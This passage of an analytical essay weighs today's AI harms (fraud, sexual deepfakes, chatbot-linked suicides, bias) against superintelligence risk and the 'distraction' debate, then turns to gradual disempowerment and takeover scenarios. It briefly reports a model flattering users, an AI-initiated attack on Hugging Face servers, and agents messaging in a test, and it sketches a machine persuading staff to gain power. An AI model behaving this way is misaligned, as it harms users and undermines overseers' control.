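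These experiments partially support Russell's warning. X's ranked feed changed some opinions. It also changed which accounts people followed, the kind of lasting shift in taste he worried about. But it did not make people more partisan, and nothing in the results suggests that the feed had planned the shift. Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, so ranking posts to maximise clicks would not have favoured the hostile ones. However, both kinds of political post got more engagement than other posts, and earlier work cited by Stray and colleagues found that toxic posts attract more engagement.

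Changing a feed's order is also different from using social media at all. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports that using Facebook has both effects. The harm to well-being could come from the time people spend on Facebook or from comparing themselves with others, whatever order the posts are in.

### Fraud with borrowed voices and faces

Harm to individuals is easier to show, because they can say what they lost. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what appeared to be the company's finance chief and other colleagues. They were all fakes, and he transferred about $25 million on their instructions. In a simpler scam aimed at ordinary families, a caller uses a few seconds of a grandson's voice from social media to imitate him and say he urgently needs bail.

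Criminals also use AI to write text, since many frauds begin with a message. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes criminal networks that used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by non-native speakers. One network specialised in "pig butchering", in which a scammer builds a friendship over a long chat and then offers a fake investment. It replied to a stranger's Facebook post with a message about golf.

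The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, including nearly $4.9 billion from people over 60. The total doesn't show how much of the fraud depended on AI. If AI played a part in 1 percent of the losses, that would be $166 million, and 20 percent would be $3.3 billion. Either figure could overstate the harm AI caused, because a gang that now clones voices might have stolen much of the same money with ordinary phone calls. But many victims never report fraud, and few can tell whether a machine wrote the messages.

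### Sexual deepfakes

A fake sexual image harms the person it depicts even if everyone knows it is fake, so the argument that people ignore AI material does not apply. Anyone with a photograph of a classmate can make such an image in a few seconds with software built only for that purpose.

UNICEF reported in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year, an estimate based on surveys. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The charity counts only the videos its analysts find, so its figures show that such videos have become much more common but not how many exist.

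General-purpose products can add to the problem very quickly. Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into X, discovered that it would undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's pictures that it had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The estimate used a broad definition of "sexualised" and did not establish how many of the images showed real people who had not consented. Although the total is uncertain, the evidence of serious damage is probably clearer for this harm than for any other in this section that involves deception or fake content.

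### Chatbots and people in distress

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. She alleged that one of its chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship. The company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

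The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025. Four concerned suicides, and the other three involved people who said that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions or a mental breakdown.

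The conversations in these cases are evidence of what the chatbots wrote, some of it shocking, but they don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who is already ill may talk to it more as the illness gets worse, and a lawyer will naturally quote the worst passages from thousands of pages.

Chatbots can be too agreeable, and companies' training can cause this. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams and colleagues had tested this mechanism on simulated users, and here it affected a product with hundreds of millions of real users.

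Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed one of their own quarrels with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up, yet they rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. This harm is measurable but far smaller than those alleged in court.

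In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, and a chatbot that persuades someone to call a friend may save a life. The figures show how many people a chatbot's answers could harm or help. To know the net effect on suicide, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't use chatbots, or study what happens when a company changes its model.

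### Bias, surveillance and jobs

Critics who want more attention for present harms usually mean more than manipulation, and they often begin with biased decisions. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost and treated that as a measure of how ill the patient was. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers could measure the bias because they had the program's scores and the patients' records. Most people refused a job or a loan have no comparable data, so the total harm from biased software is unknown.

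Surveillance is even harder to measure, since the people who do it have reasons to hide it. By early 2025, the Washington Post had found at least eight Americans whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified them. There may be many more, because police do not always reveal that they used the software. A count of arrests would also leave out people who avoid protests because a camera might identify them, which may be the greater harm in countries where the government punishes dissent.

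Payroll records make job losses easier to track. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young* (2026) that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They did not find that AI was displacing workers across the economy. AI's share of the gap is less certain than its size, because software companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. A young programmer who can't find a first job can lose more than a year's pay, because she may never get the experience that a second job requires.

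## Does worry about superintelligence draw attention from present harms?

Many people who study biased software, wrongful arrests and deepfakes think that warnings about superintelligence make those problems harder to fix. *Nature*'s editors gave two reasons in a June 2023 editorial, excerpted in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to develop AI, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also lets executives and technologists dominate the debate while other groups get no say. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) complained that the editors had dismissed the risk itself "pretty summarily, without engagement".

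Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), had made a similar case that March with Bender and two colleagues. Their statement (DAIR, 2023) answered the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-made media, but objected that it addressed none of the harm already under way: companies' exploitation of workers and taking of people's data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts blame from companies to machines.

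In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote that company research misdirects regulators towards "imaginary scenarios". According to Swoboda and colleagues, Melanie Mitchell told a newspaper in 2024 that focusing on existential threats takes attention from things that are "really important right now".

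Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, explain how the distraction would work. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people tend to look where others are looking. Rules written for one danger can also get in the way of dealing with another. If a government bans the open release of models to keep a dangerous one from spreading, it will be harder for outsiders to inspect models and for small companies to compete. They would let research on existential risk continue, but they compare the risk to an asteroid strike, which has happened before and still receives little funding.

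Calling worry about superintelligence a distraction makes sense only if the risk is small. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent would want money and staff moved towards preventing it, and would not call that a distraction. The argument therefore combines a factual claim, that the worry takes resources from work on present harms, with a judgement that the resources were better used there. Evidence about budgets and laws can test only the factual claim.

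### Who gains from the warnings?

Critics also ask why the people who warn of extinction are so often the ones building AI. O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, called the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025). O'Sullivan argues that a company that presents itself as humanity's guardian can ask for enormous investment and very little regulation, and that its safety researchers then give it moral cover. Bender was still making this charge in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She said the companies tell people to "look over here" so that people ignore environmental damage and exploited workers.

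The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* attributes a different motive to the companies. In 2023 Altman suggested that the US government should license those it trusted to train AI models, and the head of a smaller company, Stability AI, called such licences "a kinda moat". On this view, the large companies want regulation because they can afford to comply and their competitors can't. O'Sullivan and *Nature*'s editors think that talk of extinction helps companies avoid regulation. Both views could be right about a company that wants light rules that are still too expensive for its competitors.

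In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to take precautions against catastrophes if they spent more than $100 million training a model. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic thought, after the bill was amended, that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The opposition counts against the idea that the big companies wanted regulation to keep out competitors. It fits O'Sullivan's suspicion better, since OpenAI had warned about catastrophe and then fought a bill meant to prevent one.

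Companies have also made the distraction argument. In *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd'*, Mollman (2023) quotes Aidan Gomez, whose company sells language models to businesses, calling those debates an "absurd use of our time". Nick Clegg said much the same when he was Meta's president of global affairs. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of Richards's co-authors, is a vice president at Google. A company can also gain from dismissing extinction risk, because it may escape rules on its most capable models. If self-interest can explain both the warnings and the dismissals, we can't use it to judge which are true.

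Warning about extinction also carried little legal risk for a company in 2023, because nobody can sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had paused training and shelved a model it had planned to sell. OpenAI may still have exaggerated the danger for effect, but a company that only wanted publicity would have had little reason to withhold the product.

### The argument as premises

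Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument to see whether it holds up. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets AI companies steer public debate towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws for future AI.

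The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in policy debates about many industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that AI companies consistently steer the public towards distant risks. Google's chief executive, for example, called his chatbot's historically inaccurate pictures "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Among politicians, Governor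 Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported". Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so readers have a reason to check the reasoning, as they do with Gomez's. Most of it is sound. The weakest part is the reply about executives. If companies normally deny that their products are dangerous, the comparison with tobacco doesn't explain why AI companies advertise the danger, whereas O'Sullivan at least offers an explanation.

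Swoboda and colleagues also mainly show that nobody has proved the argument. They concede that some distraction is possible. For instance, a person worried about bias might fund cleaning the data that models learn from, while one worried about loss of control might think this useless. A real but modest effect would be hard to see in a handful of examples from California and Washington.

### What the headlines did

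Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The experiments included 10,800 people, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

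Hoes and Gilardi had each participant read either five headlines with short introductions or none. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened.

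Whichever headlines they had read, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. Headlines about extinction raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with seeing no headlines.

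| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment accounts for Hoes and Gilardi testing many hypotheses at once, which makes some striking results likely by chance.

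Six of the seven changes are increases, so people who read about extinction became, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate harms. The exception is the fall in impact in Study 2, which just misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The distraction argument predicts such a fall, and it is plausible that reading that AI might kill everyone makes a biased hiring program seem less important. The fall did not recur in Study 3. If the two estimates are about equally precise, which their unadjusted P values allow, they average to a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. A fall that small could easily be chance, but the experiments don't rule out a real effect. Half the participants in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, which might also explain part of the difference between the results.

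A more basic limitation of the ratings is that a participant can rate both dangers highly, while a minister with one slot in the legislative calendar has to choose between them. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor approximation of the autumn of 2026, when warnings from company insiders were in the news for weeks.

Public concern may not have much influence on AI policy anyway. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. When the public cares little about an issue, officials and lobbyists mostly decide what happens to it. The study also tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children were the most likely to move people to act, and messages about extinction were the least likely to do so in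 every group. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to prevent extinction, and they advise campaigners to pursue that goal by talking about jobs and children. This advice makes sense only if attention to one danger can help address the other.

### Money and staff

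The share of resources that goes to present harms can fall even when the amount rises. Suppose a regulator employs 10 people on AI, all of whom work on present harms. If warnings about extinction lead the government to hire 20 more, and 2 of these join the original 10, the share working on present harms falls from 100 to 40 percent while their number rises to 12. If the government instead hires nobody and moves 6 of the original 10 to superintelligence, the share also falls to 40 percent, but only 4 people still work on present harms. Critics who say that worry about superintelligence takes resources from present harms are right only in the second case.

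Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence on this from Grunewald, who in 2023 looked for signs that present harms were getting less attention. He works on AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction. Most of the grants he listed had grown. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a timetable.

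Grunewald also compared Google searches and found that interest in extinction had no clear effect on interest in most present harms. The exception was copyright, where interest fell as interest in extinction rose, but he could not rule out other causes.

These figures make it unlikely that funding for work on present harms collapsed. But they come from the first months after the warnings, and foundations often plan grants long in advance. They also don't show whether the grants would have grown even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. O'Sullivan points out that philanthropists from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, have put significant sums into AI safety. Most of those donors would probably not have given the money to the Algorithmic Justice League instead, but the jobs they fund can draw young researchers away from work on present harms.

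The critics have better evidence from Britain. In 2023 its government gave £100 million to a taskforce on the most capable models, which later became the AI Security Institute. At the government's AI summit that November, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with dangers related to extinction, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias, one of the critics' main concerns. But the government attributed this decision to its interest in national security and crime, so fear of superintelligence may have had little to do with it.

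O'Sullivan describes the institute's mandate as centred on "extreme, hypothetical risks", but its researchers helped run the largest of the persuasion trials. In that trial, money the government had raised for extreme risks paid for research on a present risk.

### Laws for present harms and laws for frontier models

O'Sullivan's first example from legislation is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which he says mentions civil rights and discrimination but puts its strongest obligations on companies that train frontier models, the most capable of their time. Swoboda and colleagues cite it as evidence that worry about superintelligence has not drawn attention from present harms, because the order covers bias, fraud and lost jobs. Both descriptions are accurate. The order required companies to report on their largest models, while its measures on present harms mostly told government agencies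 to write guidance. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, months before O'Sullivan's essay appeared.

A list of the main measures since then looks different.

| Measure | Aimed mainly at | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful manipulation by AI | Present harms | Binding since February 2025 |
| US Take It Down Act | Sexual deepfakes and similar images | Law since May 2025 |
| California law on companion chatbots | Users in distress, children | Law since October 2025 |
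| EU duties for the most capable models | Frontier models | Binding since August 2025 |
| California law on frontier transparency | Frontier models | Law since September 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Frontier models | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| US order on testing before release | Frontier models | Voluntary, June 2026 |
| White House accord | Frontier models | Voluntary, September 2026 |

The European Union's AI Act forbids systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The Act is a good test of the distraction argument because the European Commission wrote the first draft in 2021, before ChatGPT. That draft banned only subliminal techniques and had no rules for frontier models. By the time the EU adopted the Act in 2024, after a year of warnings about extinction, lawmakers had paid attention to both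 issues, adding rules for frontier models and widening the ban to cover manipulation and deception.

American lawmakers have found it easier to act on present harms than on superintelligence. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. More than half the states have laws on deepfakes in elections. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's, one because it restricted free speech and the other because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. These legal protections are therefore bigger obstacles to stronger laws against political deepfakes than talk of superintelligence is.

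Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is the clearest case of a politician putting narrow systems first. The bill covered only the largest models, and he objected that smaller, specialised ones could be just as disruptive or more so. He also said the bill could burden California's AI companies and hold back innovation, so concern about small models may not have been his main reason. In the autumn of 2025 he signed a law requiring the biggest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Two weeks later he signed another requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, so regulating the biggest developers did not keep California from also addressing a present harm.

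Worry about superintelligence doesn't seem to be keeping legislatures from addressing present harms, since binding AI laws are not mostly about frontier models. Those laws may go unenforced, though, and no one has published a count of how many officials work on laws about frontier models and how many work on laws about present harms.

### The autumn of 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord calls for four layers of oversight at each company: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. It lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems as risks, but not deepfakes, discrimination or lost jobs.

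Executives negotiated with the president about dangers from their most advanced models, and the result was a self-regulation pact. The critics could have predicted much of this. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define their own oversight. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the pact's signers "believe" that each company "should" act. The sociologist Alondra Nelson, quoted by Puresource News, sees the White House, OpenAI and Congress converging on "a narrow vision of AI regulation" limited to national security and frontier models. The same report mentions an exception, Trump's request that Congress put child safety first.

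People worried about superintelligence did not get what they wanted either. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called in mid-September for slower development and binding regulation of every American frontier company. According to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, Marcus observed that the accord has nothing about pace and summed up its message as "We agree not to be regulated." Present harms lost out in the accord because the administration opposes regulation in general. The warnings did give the companies an occasion to sign something, which partly supports *Nature*'s editors. But they also moved at least one member of Congress to press for regulation. After Wang's post in November, Common Dreams quoted a congresswoman asking how many more engineers would have to warn of catastrophe "for us to regulate this industry".

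On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the new term captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Federal memos could now apply the term to a hospital program that underestimates how ill Black patients are. O'Sullivan's complaint that grand language hides ordinary failures is hard to dismiss here. But the White House was promoting the technology, and people who fear superintelligence had no part in that. The distraction argument tends to treat hype and fear as one thing because both make AI sound powerful, even though a government that believes the hype will want to build faster and one that shares the fear should want to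 slow down.

The events of 2026 also make it harder to sort harms into present and hypothetical ones. When Hanna and Bender called rogue machines a fantasy, they could point out that no AI system had attacked anyone on its own initiative. Since July, Hugging Face has had servers to repair after such an attack, and a legal non-profit in California has sued OpenAI over it. An official who works to prevent another attack is dealing with a present harm, even if she took the job out of fear of superintelligence.

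No one seems to have repeated Hoes and Gilardi's experiments since the insiders' warnings, so we don't know whether months of such news have made people care less about bias or fraud. The federal government's priorities should become clearer in early February 2027, when the "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump set up in October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The force is made up of senior officials and is to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies.

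## Are these two separate dangers?

The two dangers may overlap, although people arguing over which deserves more attention assume they are separate. Present harms could add up to an existential catastrophe, a machine could gain power by manipulating people, and a public that is wrong about the facts may govern every kind of AI badly. If any of this is true, work on one danger is partly work on the other.

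### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

Most people who write about existential risk are thinking of a single catastrophic event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this decisive risk. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse permanently. Hinton told CNN in 2023 that Gebru's worries about AI were not as "existentially serious" as his own. If Kasirzadeh is right, the harms Gebru worries about could be the early stages of an existential catastrophe.

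Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals have hacked millions of household devices and use them to attack power and phone networks, while small laboratories use AI to design germs. Governments watch everyone, so people censor themselves and trust nobody. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People don't believe what their governments tell them, and regional conflicts grow into wars no one can stop.

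The cyberattack is the weak point of the story. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could destroy a fragile society, but losing electricity on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Covid is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years.

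Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast society repairs them. Suppose we measure damage from 0 to 100, where 100 is collapse, and society repairs a fifth of the existing damage each year. If AI adds 4 points a year, damage levels off at 20, because repair then equals new damage. If AI adds 6, damage levels off at 30, which leaves society worse off but stable.

Now suppose that damage also weakens the ability to repair. If D is the damage so far and a is the harm AI adds each year, the yearly change is

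a − 0.2 × D × (1 − D/100).

With 4 points of new harm a year, damage settles at about 28, but if a shock pushes it above 72, society can no longer stop it from rising. With 6 points a year, damage reaches 100 after about fifty years even without a shock, because repair never exceeds 5 points a year.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. Kasirzadeh thinks that accumulating damage makes society less able to correct itself. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that she models only the feedback that makes things worse. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he expects people to notice what is happening, organise and fight back, as they have during earlier upheavals.

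The formula also assumes that collapse is permanent, because a society at 100 repairs nothing. Kasirzadeh doesn't show that collapse would be permanent either. She describes how several crises could make recovery very hard, but a catastrophe is existential only if recovery never happens. She accepts that researchers still need to test models of this kind against history.

### Institutions that no longer need people

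In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without any collapse. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people's work. That dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

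You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because you have earned some yourself. Pay for work has made up about 60 percent of the American economy for over a century. If AI does most of the work more cheaply, most of that money will no longer go to workers, and businesses will have less reason to make what people want.

Governments have also needed people, and they extended schooling and political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers, willing soldiers and cooperative taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would be in a similar position. If it also had automated police, it would no longer have to worry about officers refusing orders.

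The need for living believers has limited how much harm ideas can do. A community that adopts a ruinous ideology tends to fail, and the ideology fails with it. But if AI systems write, recommend and pass on most of what circulates, an idea could spread while ruining the people who hold it. Manipulation is therefore part of how this harm would happen, even though no AI system has to plan a takeover.

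People could lose control even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks, because a company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't. Countries face the same pressure. Fixing one institution can also make another worse. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state at a time when it no longer needs them. In the milder outcome, people are rich but have little say. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford necessities.

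Oil states are a less gloomy precedent than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so an institution can outlast the conditions that produced it. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians as workers, soldiers and officials.

Jedlička mainly objects that people in these scenarios hardly resist. He cites the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 for limits on AI. These examples only partly support his objection. The Luddites' direct effect was short-lived, and the writers had leverage because the studios needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that leverage. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while employers and governments still depend on people.

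He is more convincing about differences between countries. Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome "global and permanent", but the European Union, China and the United States already govern AI differently, and Europe's stronger protection for workers may soften the shock. Countries that hold back could fall behind those that don't, but that pressure has not made all countries adopt the same labour laws or form of government. Jedlička concedes that past success at self-correction does not guarantee success against machines cleverer than people.

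### P(dystopia)

People in the AI industry like to ask one another for their "P(doom)", the probability they give to AI wiping out humanity or causing some other catastrophe. At a conference in Montreal in the autumn of 2026, Marcus suggested that people in the industry think more about P(dystopia), according to Zuckerman, who helped organise the event. Marcus worried most that governments would use AI surveillance to stay in power, which he thought more pressing than most extinction scenarios.

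Marcus doesn't dismiss the other danger. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him as saying that Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon, but that Coxon's account of the laboratories was "disconcerting (and plausible)". In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that the warnings have made surveillance more likely. He says people who feared AI made governments covet it by calling it world-changing. His main example is a dispute in which Amodei resisted letting the American military use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then signed a contract with OpenAI that Marcus considers full of loopholes. Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps" part of Hegseth's motive.

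Zuckerman adds that a dystopia could last as long as extinction. If a government learned to keep itself in power by controlling what people know, it could trap every later generation. Dictatorships have always fallen eventually, but they have always relied on human enforcers. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces held back while about 70,000 people marched, and the country's leader left office nine days later. Automated forces would hold back only if someone ordered them to. Permanent tyranny is therefore more plausible than history alone would suggest, though it would require machines that nobody has built yet.

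Under the usual, broader definition, such a future would count as existential if it were a tyranny that could never end. Swoboda and colleagues propose using the term mainly for extinction, which would exclude it.

### Persuasion as a route to power

A machine that wanted power would not need to win over a whole electorate. It might need one engineer to copy a file or one official to approve a contract. Suppose it approaches people with the right access one at a time. Each has a 1 percent chance of agreeing and a 5 percent chance of reporting the approach, and otherwise ignores it. The chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is

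1 / (1 + 5) ≈ 17 percent.

If people were as likely to agree as to report, the chance would be 50 percent. The chance depends on how often people agree compared with how often they report, and the persuasion trials measured neither. In those trials, AI shifted opinions or raised small donations, which is much easier than getting an engineer to betray an employer. The trials are still a useful warning sign, because a model that keeps getting better at the easier task may also be getting better at the harder one.

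AI companies have disagreed about whether to treat persuasion as a severe danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that lists which abilities it tests for before release, originally tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with it through its usage rules and misuse investigations. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to the abilities that could trigger extra precautions. Anthropic had left persuasion out of its own thresholds in October 2024 because it thought the ability was not yet well enough understood.

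OpenAI's approach makes sense for customers, since the company can ban a campaign that breaks its rules. But usage rules don't bind models, so the approach does little about a model that manipulates the company's own staff. Google DeepMind also classed manipulation as misuse, so its threshold was mainly about people who use a model to manipulate others. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models, published in July 2025, at least includes both harmful manipulation and loss of control in the risk assessment expected of companies.

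### Governing AI without agreed facts

Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, told the Montreal conference that people in a democracy can't act together without information they believe. She called information integrity "the mother of all battles". If she is right, manipulation also makes superintelligence harder to govern. Legislators must agree that a project is dangerous before they can pause it, and much of the evidence will come from company records that most people can't check.

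Zuckerman reports several signs that this shared information is getting worse. In tests by public broadcasters, 45 percent of AI answers about the news had a significant problem, usually with how they credited sources, and 20 percent contained outdated or invented details. One reason may be that 60 percent of reputable news sites block at least one of the programs that collect text for AI companies and search engines, while less than 10 percent of misinformation sites do. Researchers at McGill University found that 39 percent of ChatGPT's advice about voting in Quebec came from an amateur's website full of errors.

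The same researchers looked at Alberta's referendum on leaving Canada. Aengus Bridgman, who led the work, estimated that about 75 percent of the traffic on sites like X favoured leaving, and he found AI-made YouTube channels with 40 million views promoting independence. Voters then rejected leaving by about three to one. The videos didn't persuade most voters, but a minister who judged public opinion from X would have thought that most Albertans wanted to leave.

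The effect on AI policy is harder to establish. Congress outlawed the publication of sexual deepfakes even though Americans disagreed about most other issues. Officials and lobbyists also settle much of AI policy with little public attention, so a better-informed public might change it less than Ressa hopes. Nor would agreement on facts settle how much risk to accept. Marcus and Coxon know roughly the same facts about the laboratories but disagree about how soon to worry.

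### Would it be enough to fix ordinary human failings?

If people cause most AI disasters through carelessness, greed or malice, perhaps there is no need to study superintelligence at all. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty and reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only if people are reckless, ignorant or malicious in how they build, use or regulate it.
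2. So people can reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. They already have other good reasons to do that.
4. Work aimed specifically at superintelligence therefore needs few extra resources.

The argument is attractive because the remedies, such as careful testing and honest marketing, would also reduce fraud and bias. Swoboda and colleagues agree that many serious risks come from ordinary failings, but doubt that all of them do. For example, several groups of researchers could each publish harmless work that becomes dangerous when someone combines it. A defender can answer that failing to foresee this was a human failing too. But then every technological accident is a human failing by definition, and the advice to reduce human failings no longer gives practical guidance.

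For the advice to be useful, someone has to say which failings matter, and they may need to study the same scenarios that, according to the argument, they should neglect. When OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym test continue after the June alarm, general advice to be careful would not have helped them predict what agents exchanging messages might do next.

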